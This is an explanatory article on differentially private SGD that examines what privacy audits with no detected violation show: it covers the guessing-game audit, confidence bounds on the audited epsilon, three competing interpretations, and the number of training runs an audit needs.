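# Audits of DP-SGD that find no privacy violation: what they do and do not establish

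## DP-SGD, its privacy guarantee, and how an audit tests it

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is the standard method for training a machine-learning model with a proven limit on what the model can reveal about any one training example. Ordinary training has no such limit, and an attacker with access to the finished model can often tell whether a particular record was in the training data and can sometimes recover the record itself. DP-SGD caps each example's influence on every update and adds random noise to hide the influence that remains. A mathematical analysis then converts the amount of noise and the length of training into ε (epsilon), an upper bound on the leakage. A smaller ε means a stricter limit on what an attacker can learn.

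The privacy analysis covers the algorithm on paper, but the model is trained by code, and programmers make mistakes often enough to matter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) lists faults that researchers had found in implementations of DP-SGD, in generators of synthetic data and in the sparse vector technique, a simple routine most of whose implementations turned out not to be private at all. To look for such faults, an auditor attacks the training procedure, counts how often the attack succeeds, and calculates the smallest ε consistent with that success rate. If this audited ε exceeds the developer's claimed ε, either the code or the proof is wrong. Most audits of standard DP-SGD find no such violation. How much a clean audit is worth depends on the details of both the guarantee and the attack.

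### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. The definition applies to a randomised algorithm M, one that can give different outputs on the same input. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

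The datasets are fixed, and the probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices. When M is a training procedure, its output is a model, and S can be any set of models that an attacker might find informative. If D′ is D without Alice's record, the inequality means that Alice's participation cannot make the trained model much more likely to fall in S. The small additive term δ allows for rare failures. It must be well below 1/n, where n is the number of records, because an algorithm that publishes one record at random satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

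Suppose a fair coin decides whether Alice's record goes into the training data, and an attacker guesses the result from the output. With δ = 0, the attacker is right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 99.97% at ε = 8. Values as high as 8 are used in practice because a smaller ε requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji et al., 2026) cites earlier results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where accuracy was about 60% at a proven ε near 1, over 80% at an ε near 8, and over 99% without privacy.

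"Neighbouring" has more than one meaning. Under the add-or-remove convention, D and D′ are neighbours if one of them contains a single extra record. Under the replacement convention, they have the same size and differ in one record. A less common convention swaps the record for a blank. A replacement is one removal and one addition, so the same algorithm has roughly twice the ε under replacement. The usual analysis of DP-SGD uses add-or-remove, so an auditor who replaces a record and compares the result with an add-or-remove claim can report a violation when only the definitions differ.

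### One step of DP-SGD

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient for a training example is the direction of parameter change that increases the error on that example fastest. Each of the thousands of training steps averages these gradients over a batch of examples and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) gave DP-SGD, the private version of this method, its present form.

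At each step of DP-SGD, Poisson subsampling adds every record to the batch independently with the same probability q. With 60,000 records and q = 0.01, the batch has 600 records on average, but its size varies from step to step. A given record is left out of about 99% of steps. This randomness helps privacy because an attacker who looks at one step does not know whether the record took part. But Poisson subsampling is hard to program efficiently, and many implementations instead shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged this discrepancy in their own work.

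The program next computes a separate gradient g for each example in the batch and clips it to a maximum length C:

clip(g, C) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖).

With a clipping norm of C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and keeps its direction, while a gradient of length 0.3 stays as it is. Ordinary training sometimes clips gradients too, for stability, but usually after averaging, when one extreme example may already have dominated the average. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient separately because, without a cap, an attacker could choose a record whose gradient was large enough to stand out above any fixed amount of noise.

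The program then adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise, drawn from a bell curve, to every coordinate of the sum. The noise has standard deviation σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier. Finally it divides by the expected batch size qn, where n is the number of records, and updates the parameters θ with learning rate η:

θ ← θ − η · (1/(qn)) · (Σ clip(g, C) + noise).

Modi and colleagues divide by the expected batch size rather than the actual one, so the divisor does not depend on whether a particular record was in the batch.

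### From one step to a proven ε

Privacy accounting is the calculation of a training run's total ε. A single step, with its cap C and noise σC, satisfies differential privacy by a standard result about Gaussian noise. Subsampling multiplies the step's ε by roughly q. The privacy losses of all the steps must then be combined, and most of the progress in accounting has come from this stage. Adding up the ε of every step gives totals above 10,000 for accurate neural networks, too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

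The improvement is possible because leakage is random. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with the record and its probability without it. Some steps produce outputs that are more likely with the record and others produce outputs that are more likely without it, so over T steps the losses partly cancel and the total grows roughly like √T instead of T. Abadi and colleagues tracked the moments of this loss, which are averages that describe the shape of its distribution and add up from step to step. For q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, they obtained ε ≈ 1.26, while the best general-purpose theorem of the time gave 9.34 for the same algorithm. Later accounting methods compute the whole distribution of the loss numerically and give still tighter bounds.

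This arithmetic assumes the attacker sees every noisy update. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) explains that differential privacy does not require this assumption. Researchers make it because they know of no other way to do the analysis for deep networks. For convex models, whose error has a simple bowl shape, a direct analysis of the final model exists and gives a stronger guarantee. The proof also covers any dataset and any gradient of length at most C, even one that no real example could produce. Because further processing of an output cannot increase the leakage, the proven ε also holds for an attacker who sees only the final model, though it may be larger than necessary in that case.

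An audit of DP-SGD involves three different values of ε. The proven ε is the accountant's upper bound. The true ε is the smallest value for which the differential privacy inequality holds for the code as it runs, under a stated form of access. The audited ε is a lower bound on the true ε, apart from the small chance of error in any statistical bound. If the code and proof are correct, the true ε is at most the proven ε. Nobody can in general compute the true ε, because that would require searching over every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible set of outputs.

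### The audit as a guessing game

In 2021, Nasr and colleagues described the audit as a game with three roles. A crafter chooses a dataset D and one extra record, the canary, which is added to D to make D′. A trainer picks D or D′ at random and trains on it. A distinguisher receives the result and guesses which dataset was used. It usually computes a score, such as the finished model's error on the canary, and compares it with a threshold. If the score is the error, the distinguisher guesses "in" when it is below the threshold, because models trained on the canary tend to have a smaller error on it. One round gives almost no evidence, so the auditor plays many and computes two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the canary for which the distinguisher guesses "in". The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of models trained without the canary for which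 it guesses "in".

The link to ε takes one line. Let S be the set of outputs on which the distinguisher guesses "in". Then the probability of S with the canary is the TPR, the probability of S without it is the FPR, and the definition of differential privacy becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

This holds for every attack, clever or clumsy, because any fixed rule for guessing defines some set S. Solving for ε gives

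ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

The same argument applied to the guess "out" gives a second bound, ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ)/FNR), where FNR = 1 − TPR is the rate of missed detections. Auditors use the larger of the two bounds. One attack that does well enough refutes a claimed ε, but if an attack does badly, the claim could still be false, because a stronger attack might succeed.

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without, and sets δ = 10⁻⁵. The attack guesses "in" for 300 of the models with the canary and for 20 of those without. The raw rates are 0.30 and 0.02, so the rule gives ln(0.29999/0.02) = 2.71.

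That number is not yet a valid lower bound, because the counts vary by chance. Another 1,000 models might have produced 26 false alarms. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) accounts for this by replacing each raw rate with the unfavourable end of a Clopper-Pearson interval, a confidence interval computed exactly from the binomial distribution of the count. For 300 detections in 1,000, the lower end is 27.2%, the rate at which 300 or more detections would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 20 false alarms in 1,000, the upper end is 3.07%, the rate at which 20 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Each limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so both hold with at least 95% confidence. With these limits, the rule gives an audited ε of 2.18.

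The drop from 2.71 to 2.18 can change the audit's result. If the claimed ε is 2.5, the raw rates would suggest a violation and the corrected ones would not. If the claimed ε is 2, the audit reports a violation either way. With 100 models on each side and the same rates (30 detections, 2 false alarms), the audited ε would be only 1.10, so the number of training runs strongly affects what an audit can detect.

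The correction lowers the audited ε more when the attack rarely succeeds. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 4 and attacked them 1,000 times, using an ordinary image as the canary. The TPR was 0.017 and the FPR was 0.002. The raw rates would give an ε of about 2.1, but the confidence limits reduced the audited ε to 0.31. But the bound needs few assumptions. Jagielski and colleagues stress that the confidence level concerns only the randomness of the repeated trials and does not depend on any model of how training behaves.

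### Trade-off curves and Gaussian differential privacy

The game above used one threshold and got one pair of error rates. A stricter threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more canaries. The trade-off curve gives, for each false alarm rate α, the lowest miss rate that any attack can reach. A higher curve means better privacy. If the curve is the line 1 − α, which an attacker can reach by guessing at random, the output carries no information about the canary. A single (ε, δ) guarantee means that the curve lies on or above a boundary made of straight segments. One algorithm satisfies many such pairs at once, with a smaller ε requiring a larger δ, and the curve determines all of them.

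Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, singled out one family of curves that a single number μ describes. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP) if detecting the canary is at least as hard as telling, from one draw, whether a number came from a bell curve centred at 0 or from one centred at μ, both with variance 1. In a formula, with Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, the rate of missed detections at false-alarm rate α is at least

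Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

At μ = 1 and 5% false alarms, even the best attack misses about 74% of the time. Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates to about 7%, which they regard as basically no privacy. There is an exact conversion back to the usual terms:

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

At δ = 10⁻⁵, μ = 1 corresponds to an ε of about 4.4.

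GDP suits DP-SGD because DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise. If the canary is in every batch and its clipped gradient has the full length C, including it shifts the noisy sum by C along one direction. The noise has standard deviation σC, so one step satisfies GDP with μ = 1/σ and no smaller value. The μ values of the steps combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives √T/σ after T steps. With subsampling, the tradeoff curve is no longer exactly Gaussian, which complicates audits that use the Gaussian shape to draw stronger conclusions from few training runs.

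### What the auditor sees and what the auditor inserts

Audits of DP-SGD differ in the auditor's access. With every-step access, the auditor sees the noisy update or the model at each step, as the proof assumes. With final-model access, the auditor sees only the finished model, and sometimes only its answers to queries. Papers often call these "white-box" and "black-box" access, but Modi and colleagues point out that authors use the two terms inconsistently, and write "full state" and "hidden state" instead. Final-model access is closer to what outsiders have when a company publishes a trained model. Every-step access is realistic in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and exchange updates.

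Audits also use different kinds of canary. An input canary is a training example, such as a photograph with the wrong label or a blank image, whose gradient the program computes in the ordinary way. A gradient canary is a gradient that the auditor adds directly to the sum. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used one that was zero except at a single coordinate, which they set to C. This gradient has the maximum length that clipping allows at every step. The gradient of an input canary, by contrast, depends on the current model, and it may shrink as the model learns the example or overlap with the gradients of real data. Auditors can also choose the entire dataset, which the definition of differential privacy permits.

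The score an audit uses depends on the auditor's access. With access to every step, Nasr and colleagues in 2023 used the dot product of each noisy update with the canary's gradient, which measures how far the update points in the canary's direction. After rescaling, this score has mean 0 without the canary and mean 1 with it, and standard deviation σ in both cases. Telling these two distributions apart is the GDP problem from above, and each step gives new observations. With access to the final model, they used the model's error on the canary as the score, and each trained model gave only one observation.

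What the auditor sees and what it inserts are separate choices. The 2023 audits tested input and gradient canaries with access to every step, but only input canaries with access to just the final model. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) covered the remaining combination, gradient canaries with final-model access. Its auditor fixes a sequence of gradients before training, inserts them during training, and sees only the final model. The proven ε applies to all four combinations, but the true ε may differ between them, so an audited ε means little unless we know what the auditor saw and inserted.

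### Three possible outcomes

If an audit's lower bound on ε is above the claimed ε, the audit proves a violation, apart from the small chance of error that its confidence level allows. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) planted three faults in DP-SGD code with a claimed ε of 8: one in the clipping, one in the noise calibration and one in the sampling rate. The faults raised the true ε to between 12.12 and 21.98, and the paper's new audit returned a lower bound above 8 for each.

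The audited ε can also come out just below the claimed ε, which makes the audit both clean and tight. In 2021 Nasr and colleagues trained models with a proven ε of 2 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When the attacker could see every step, insert gradients and choose the dataset, the audited ε nearly reached the proven value. Auditors do not agree on how small the gap must be. Modi and colleagues count a gap of up to about 30% as nearly tight.

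An audit is also clean, but loose, when the leakage it measures falls far below the claimed bound. On the same MNIST task, an attacker who only queried the final model about an ordinary digit did hardly better than chance. Annamalai and colleagues object that an audit is of little use for finding bugs if it passes code that leaks twice its theoretical bound. The planted faults support this objection. *Let's Ask Gauss* tested an earlier method, by Thomas Steinke and colleagues, on the same three faulty versions. That method detected none of the faults, so all three audits would have been reported as clean.

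## Three ways to read an audit that finds no violation

Someone who saw only those three clean results and didn't know about the planted faults could conclude that the code is probably correct, that the model leaks less than the proof allows, or that one attack failed and little else follows. Researchers have defended each of these readings, usually with a particular kind of clean audit in mind, and most have also stated the limits of their reading.

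### A tight audit as a check on the code

Suppose an audit usually recovers about 90% of the true ε. If the claimed ε is 8 and the code is correct, the audit should report roughly 7.2. If a fault had raised the true ε to 12, it should report about 10.8, well above the claim. So an audited ε of 7.2 makes a fault of that size unlikely. A fault that raised the true ε to 8.5 could still go undetected, but the added privacy loss would be small.

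The audits that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2023 come close to these figures. With access to every training step and a gradient canary, they audited CIFAR-10 models with proven ε values of 1, 4, 8 and 16, and obtained 0.95, 3.73, 7.09 and 13.95. They recovered between 87% and 95% of the proven ε each time, which gives some reason to expect a similar share when a fault raises the true ε.

Nasr and colleagues also tested this on faulty code. In one experiment, the claimed ε was 1.27 for a single training step, but the program added too little noise. Their audit reported a violation once the true ε reached 1.57, while three earlier methods still reported none at 2.17. In another, the random number generator could start from only 100 different seeds, so the noise was always one of 100 fixed vectors. The new audit caught this error, and two of the three earlier methods did not. A similar error,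 a reused seed, had appeared in the standard DP-SGD example for JAX, a numerical library from Google. They concluded that a tight audit can "(probabilistically) verify the correctness" of an implementation. Since theirs needed two training runs instead of thousands, they urged developers to include it in routine testing.

Those audits relied on access that outsiders rarely have. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) tried the same kind of check with final-model access and an ordinary input canary. They started training from parameters that already fitted similar data, so that the gradients of ordinary examples were small and the canary's stood out. At a proven ε of 10, the audited ε was 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.41 and 0.69 from a random start. They argue that a loose audit may not exploit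 the largest possible leakage, whereas a tight one can identify bugs.

Annamalai and colleagues make the strongest claim. They say that when an auditor tries and fails to refute a program's privacy guarantee, its users "can be assured", at a chosen level of confidence, that the guarantee holds, provided the audit is tight. They prefer audits to static analysis, which checks a program's text without running it. Static analysis tools usually require a special programming language, handle only simple algorithms, and assume that basic routines such as the noise generator work. An audit runs the actual program, including the noise generator.

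Defenders of this reading have stated other limits. Nasr and colleagues forced the canary into every batch when they looked for bugs, and they say their method would probably miss a fault in how the program samples its batches. Annamalai and De Cristofaro used the whole dataset at every step instead of subsampling, and trained small networks because each audit required hundreds of models. They leave open whether an auditor who sees only the final model can tightly audit subsampled DP-SGD on realistic tasks.

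### A loose audit as evidence of low leakage

Developers often accept a proven ε of 8 for the sake of accuracy. That bound allows an output to be about 3,000 times more probable with a record than without it, which is hard to call protection. An audit of the same model may report an ε of 2. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) describes a reading in which, when the proven value is uncomfortably large, say above 10, auditing "may be used as evidence that the 'real' privacy leakage is lower".

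An audit that attacks only the finished model, which is all that real attackers usually see, may fall well short of the proven ε even when the code is correct. Audits have nearly matched the proven ε when the attacker sees every training step. Some support for expecting a difference comes from convex models, where stronger guarantees for the final model level off as training continues, while the standard bound keeps growing. Nobody has extended those results to deep networks in general. If something similar holds there, even a perfect attack on the final model would fall short of the proven ε.

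Steinke and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, on a set of dialogues. When they cut the batch size from 2,048 to 512, the proven ε rose from 8 to 26, but the audited ε barely moved, from 2.1 to 2.0, and the model's quality was almost the same. This suggests that much of the increase in the proven ε came from the accounting. Their rule of thumb, which treats the model's error as a linear function of its parameters, estimated ε at about 6 in both cases.

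They write that heuristics cannot replace a rigorous analysis and that auditing procedures "underrepresent the privacy leakage". They also constructed training problems in which the finished model contains a record of every earlier step, so that an attacker who saw only that model could reach the full proven ε. They regard these cases as highly artificial, but the cases rule out a general theorem that hiding the intermediate models always helps.

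Modi and colleagues propose optimising the audited ε. Their metric is the largest ε that a set of current attacks can certify under a given form of access. They argue that the trainer often controls that access. For example, a company that computes its own gradients and publishes no intermediate models limits attackers to ordinary training examples and the final model. As a demonstration, they added a filter that drops unusual examples during training. This brought the audited ε close to zero without changing the proven ε.

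Modi and colleagues argue partly from incentives. If algorithm designers compete to lower the audited ε, researchers who build attacks have a reason to develop better ones, and if strong attacks keep failing under some form of access, theorists have a specific claim to try to prove. They concede that the metric is "not a formal security guarantee against all possible privacy attacks" and that it will be a "moving target" as attacks improve. They do not claim to know whether their filtered algorithm scored so well because it leaks less than the theory predicts or because existing tests are too weak to measure its leakage. For ordinary DP-SGD, they describe the record as pessimistic, because other researchers had already obtained nearly tight audits under several forms of access, including some limited to the final model.

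### Any clean audit as one failed attack

Differential privacy must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, but an auditor tests only one or a few pairs, with chosen canaries and a rule for guessing which dataset was used. On this reading, even a tight audit that finds no violation is evidence only about those choices.

In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) present a tool that compares a program's internal values on two neighbouring datasets while keeping the random numbers fixed. The tool found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. But they write that finding no bugs "does not constitute a proof of correctness", since the result covers only the datasets and program paths the test used.

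One bug they found was in a SmartNoise covariance routine, which limited extreme values in the data and set its noise for the limited data, but then computed its answer from the original data. The bug has no effect if neither of the auditor's two datasets contains an extreme value. With one large outlier, the answer can change by much more than the noise was designed to hide.

Rare failures are just as easy to miss. Cebere and colleagues mention faults that occur with probability 0.01%. If such a fault completely exposed the canary, it would break any guarantee with δ = 10⁻⁵, but an audit with 1,000 runs that included the canary would have about a 90% chance of missing it. They also cite Gilbert and McMillan's result that auditing an algorithm without any assumptions about it is computationally intractable.

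An earlier paper, *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024), gives a similar warning about evaluating training methods whose designers offer no proof of privacy and instead show that known attacks do badly. One of its examples is an algorithm that outputs 1 if a particular person's record is in the data and 0 otherwise, which gives that person no privacy. But if an evaluator attacks every record in a large dataset and pools the results, the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by at most one over the number of records, so the algorithm looks almost perfectly private.

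Aerni and colleagues point out that audits of DP-SGD avoid this averaging because they measure the attack only on canaries chosen to be vulnerable. A poor choice of canary can still cause the same problem. An auditor who inserted any record other than the target would see no change in the output and report an audited ε of 0.

In their experiments, they adapted the attack to each of five published defenses for CIFAR-10 models and aimed it at the most vulnerable examples. They found that the earlier evaluations, which used weaker attacks, had underestimated the leakage by an order of magnitude. This is evidence about defenses that, unlike DP-SGD, have no privacy proof. They also tested DP-SGD with so little noise that its proven ε was meaningless. It still resisted the stronger attacks better than all five defenses at similar accuracy, which gives the leakage reading some support.

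Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, adds that a proven guarantee also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, but expects measurements based on today's attacks to go out of date as machine learning advances. This matters for a published model, because its owner cannot take back the copies when a better attack appears. Cyffers still counts audits among the advantages of differential privacy, since they help people relate a value of ε to the risk from present-day attacks.

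### The three readings answer different questions

The three readings seem to conflict largely because they address different questions. A developer asks whether the code has a bug. A company about to publish a model asks how much an attacker could learn from it. Someone deciding whether to contribute a medical record may ask whether the guarantee holds against any attacker, now or in the future.

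The same audit result can be bad news for one reader and good news for another. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues also audited a CIFAR-10 model with final-model access. The proven ε was 8 and the audited ε was about 1.6. If the audit always recovered a fifth of the true ε, the true ε would have to reach about 40 before the audit reported a violation, so the developer learns very little about whether the code is correct. The company may be encouraged, because a serious attempt to detect one training image nearly failed. The person with the medical record learns nothing about other attacks and still has only the proof to rely on.

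A tight audit shows that an attacker with the auditor's access can learn almost as much as the proof allows. It is the developer's best result, but it should not reassure the company about leakage, at least to such an attacker.

Some researchers have contributed to more than one of these readings. Nasr and Steinke worked on both the 2023 audits that check code and the 2024 paper about hidden intermediate models. Tramèr co-wrote the 2023 audits and the warning about misleading evaluations. The remaining disagreements concern four points about how much a particular audit can support.

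### Four points of disagreement

The code-checking reading requires an audit with enough training runs to detect a fault if there is one. Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained 100 models with the canary and 100 without for each estimate. At a proven ε of 1, their average audited ε was 0.08 on MNIST and 0.00 on CIFAR-10, and they attribute the weak results at low ε to the small number of models. Annamalai and colleagues suggest that auditors could use a 99.999% confidence level for critical applications, but this reduces false reports of violations in correct code while making real faults harder to detect. In the earlier example with 1,000 models on each side, 300 detections and 20 false alarms, the audited ε was 2.18 at 95% confidence but would be about 1.6 at 99.999%, so a claimed ε of 2 would pass at the higher level on the same evidence.

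The statistics may also be invalid. Auditors commonly try many thresholds and report the best one from the same data, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting bound is "technically not valid". Annamalai and colleagues found that other auditors estimate a whole trade-off curve but attach a confidence interval that holds only for a single point. The choice of interval method can also change the result considerably. For one CIFAR-10 model with a proven ε of 8, Nasr and colleagues obtained 7.09 with a Bayesian interval and 5.80 with Clopper-Pearson.

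Inflated bounds make an audit look tighter than it is, which overstates the evidence that the code is correct. They also make low leakage harder to show, and Modi and colleagues deliberately used two shortcuts that inflate the bounds so that their own algorithm would look as bad as possible. When Annamalai and De Cristofaro fine-tuned only the last layer of a network, the highest of five audited values was 1.37, 2.10 and 4.28 at proven ε values of 1, 2 and 4. They treated these apparent violations as ordinary variation between runs. That is plausible, but it shows that auditors do not always accept a bound slightly above the claim as evidence of a violation.

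A low audited ε may also reflect a weak attack. With every-step access and a gradient canary, the audited ε comes so close to the proven ε that a better attack could add little. With final-model access there is no such benchmark, because the true ε is unknown and may be well below the proven one. This makes the jump from 0.69 to 4.96 on CIFAR-10 hard to interpret. Annamalai and De Cristofaro changed the starting parameters and kept the same simple attack. Defenders of the leakage reading can argue that a model trained from a random start really does leak less. Skeptics can answer that 0.69 might have been taken as the measure of leakage if nobody had run a stronger audit.

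Finally, the audited algorithm may differ from the deployed one. The audits whose estimates come closest to the proven ε alter the training, either by inserting a gradient directly or by putting the canary in every batch. Among the audits of DP-SGD that Annamalai and colleagues reviewed, only one was both tight and run on unmodified training code, and it covered logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. They counted the 2024 final-model audits as not tight, although the title of that paper calls them "nearly tight". Deployed code usually draws its batches at random, and an audit that puts the canary in every batch would not detect a fault in that step.

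## How many training runs an audit needs before it can detect a violation

An audit that trains too few models cannot detect a violation, however badly the code leaks. Suppose a programmer forgets to add the noise. The auditor trains 200 models with the canary and 200 without, and the attack guesses right every time. The raw rates give an infinite ε because the false positive rate is zero, but correcting for chance lowers the audited ε to about 4.0. If the developer claimed ε = 8, the audit finds no violation, even though the training provides no privacy.

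### The audit ceiling

The figure of 4.0 comes from the Clopper-Pearson interval. Seeing no false alarms in k runs does not prove that the false positive rate is zero. If the rate were p, the auditor would still see none with probability (1 − p)^k, and the upper limit is the p at which this probability drops to 2.5%:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/k).

With 200 runs on each side, p is 1.83%, so even if the attack makes no errors, the auditor can conclude only that the false positive rate is at most 1.83% and the true positive rate is at least 98.17%. The audit's lower bound on ε therefore cannot exceed ln(0.9817/0.0183) = 3.98, however strong the attack or severe the fault. (A δ of 10⁻⁵ makes no visible difference.) This maximum rises to 5.6 with 1,000 runs per side and 7.9 with 10,000.

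Read the other way, the formula gives the smallest audit that could refute a given claim, even with an attack that never errs:

| Claimed ε | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 204 |
| 8 | about 11,000 |
| 10 | about 81,000 |

For large k, p is close to 3.7/k, so the ceiling is close to ln(k/3.7). Using ten times as many runs raises the ceiling by only about 2.3, and each extra unit of ε requires about 2.7 times as many runs.

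Better statistics would help only a little. An algorithm that reports whether the canary was in the data, and is wrong on average once in every 2,982 runs, satisfies ε = 8 exactly, because the correct answer is e⁸ ≈ 2,981 times as likely as the wrong one. It has a 5% chance of making no errors in about 4,500 runs with the canary and 4,500 without. So a test that assumes nothing about the program, and wrongly flags correct code at most 5% of the time, needs at least about 4,500 runs of each kind to refute ε = 8.

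Auditors get past the ceiling by assuming that the trade-off curve is Gaussian or by taking many observations from each run. Annamalai and De Cristofaro obtained an audited ε of 6.48 on MNIST from 100 models on each side. The ceiling for that many models is 3.3, so the result depended on the Gaussian assumption.

Modi and colleagues reached the ceiling in one of their experiments. They attacked their filtered algorithm on MNIST through its gradients, using 200 models per side and setting some aside to choose the threshold. Depending on the split, the audited ε was 2.785, 3.493 or 3.903, which are the ceilings for 50, 100 and 150 runs per side when the auditor bounds each error rate at 95% confidence. The attack evidently made no mistakes, so the three values reflect only the size of the audit. Under the Gaussian assumption, the same models gave an ε between 19.6 and 27.1.

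### Attacks that make mistakes

Most attacks are far from perfect and need many more runs than the table shows. In the earlier example, the attack detected 30% of the canaries and raised false alarms 2% of the time, for a raw ε of 2.71. Suppose these are its true long-run rates and the claimed ε is 2. An errorless attack would need 30 runs to detect the violation. With 500 runs per side, an audit using this attack would detect it a little less than half the time, and with 1,000, more than 80% of the time.

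The power of an audit is the probability that it detects a violation when there is one. Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* that any two of power, the number of runs and the size of the violation determine the third. The auditor chooses the number of runs but does not know the size of the violation, and so cannot work out in advance how many runs are enough. Kutta and colleagues say that auditors often use two or three orders of magnitude more samples than they need. That is harmless for a simple statistical routine that takes a fraction of a second, but a DP-SGD sample may be a whole trained model, so auditors usually use too few.

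With too few runs, the correction can reduce a positive ε estimate to zero. Modi and colleagues went through every possible pair of counts for audits with 200, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 runs per side. Among pairs whose raw ε was positive and finite, the share that dropped to zero after the correction shrank as the number of runs grew. A normal approximation puts this share at about 3/√k for k runs per side, which is roughly a fifth at 200 runs and 3% at 10,000.

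Adding training runs barely changes the largest raw ε that correcting for sampling error can reduce to zero. At every size tested, the worst case is 11 detections and one false alarm, which gives a raw ε of ln 11 ≈ 2.4 whether k is 200 or 10,000. But an attack that averages 5.5 detections could plausibly produce 11, and one that averages 5.6 false alarms could plausibly produce just one. The corrected rates therefore overlap, and the corrected ε is zero. Extra runs help only if they bring extra detections, so an auditor who sets a threshold that only a handful of models pass gains little from most of the extra runs.

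The enumeration counts every pair equally, but real audits with weak attacks mostly produce pairs with little or no signal. Modi and colleagues audited ordinary DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at proven ε values of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, again with 200 models per side. They computed Clopper-Pearson bounds for three ways of splitting the models between choosing the threshold and testing it. Of the 15 bounds, 14 were zero and the other was 0.194. On MNIST, they used a blank image as the canary and a proven ε of 10. Using the same training and attack, the bound from an even split rose from 0.18 with 200 models per side to 0.89 with 500.

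### How many runs it takes to verify privacy

Auditors only try to refute a privacy claim. *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) studies the harder task of verifying one. Its tester can run an unknown algorithm on any dataset but cannot look inside it. The tester must accept the algorithm at least two thirds of the time if it is private, and reject it at least two thirds of the time if it is far from private. An ordinary audit gives only a version of the first guarantee, that it will rarely report a violation when the code is correct.

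For pure differential privacy (δ = 0), Gilbert and McMillan proved that no finite number of runs guarantees that an audit will detect a violation. Their argument uses an output that is extremely rare on one dataset and far rarer still on its neighbour. The ratio of the two probabilities can be large enough to violate any claimed ε. Until that output appears, the algorithm looks just like a private one, and it can take arbitrarily many runs to appear.

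A positive δ makes verification possible because it allows the privacy bound to fail on sufficiently rare outputs. If α is the smallest excess over δ that the tester must detect, the tester needs at least about 1/α² runs on each dataset, just as it takes about 1/α² tosses to distinguish two coins whose chances of heads differ by α. Detecting an excess as small as δ itself requires around ten billion runs at δ = 10⁻⁵, and 10¹⁶ at δ = 10⁻⁸, which Gilbert and McMillan consider typical. The tester must also make nearly as many runs as the algorithm has possible outputs.

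The assumptions behind these results fit DP-SGD only loosely. The outputs come from a finite list, and the tester assumes nothing about how the algorithm works, since its owner may be trying to cheat. The proof of the 1/α² lower bound also requires an ε below about 0.69. Gilbert and McMillan give a tester that works for any ε, but the number of samples it needs grows with e^(2ε) and with the number of outputs. For a neural network, the outputs are all the models that training could produce, so the tester would need far too many training runs to be practical.

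Auditors of DP-SGD avoid this by recording only whether each model's score passes a threshold, which leaves two possible outcomes. They also look for large violations, such as a true ε of 12 when the claimed ε is 8, instead of an excess the size of δ. These choices make audits practical but limit what a clean result covers. Such an audit cannot detect a leak that leaves the score unchanged, and it will usually miss the rare failures described earlier.

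Gilbert and McMillan also show that verifying a privacy guarantee is at least as hard as breaking it. Suppose a tester could verify a guarantee with r runs per dataset, and an algorithm clearly violates that guarantee on a pair of neighbouring datasets. An attacker who has r outputs from one of the two datasets could generate r fresh outputs from the first and run the tester on both batches. The tester accepts if the batches come from the same dataset and rejects if they come from different ones, so the attacker learns which dataset was used. If the guarantee is strong, this should take a very large number of outputs even for algorithms that only just fail it, so no one can verify a strong guarantee with few runs.

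The algorithm's owner could help by publishing a description of the output distributions, even one that the tester does not trust. For approximate differential privacy, the number of runs needed would then grow with √n instead of n, where n is the number of possible outputs, but for DP-SGD √n is still enormous.

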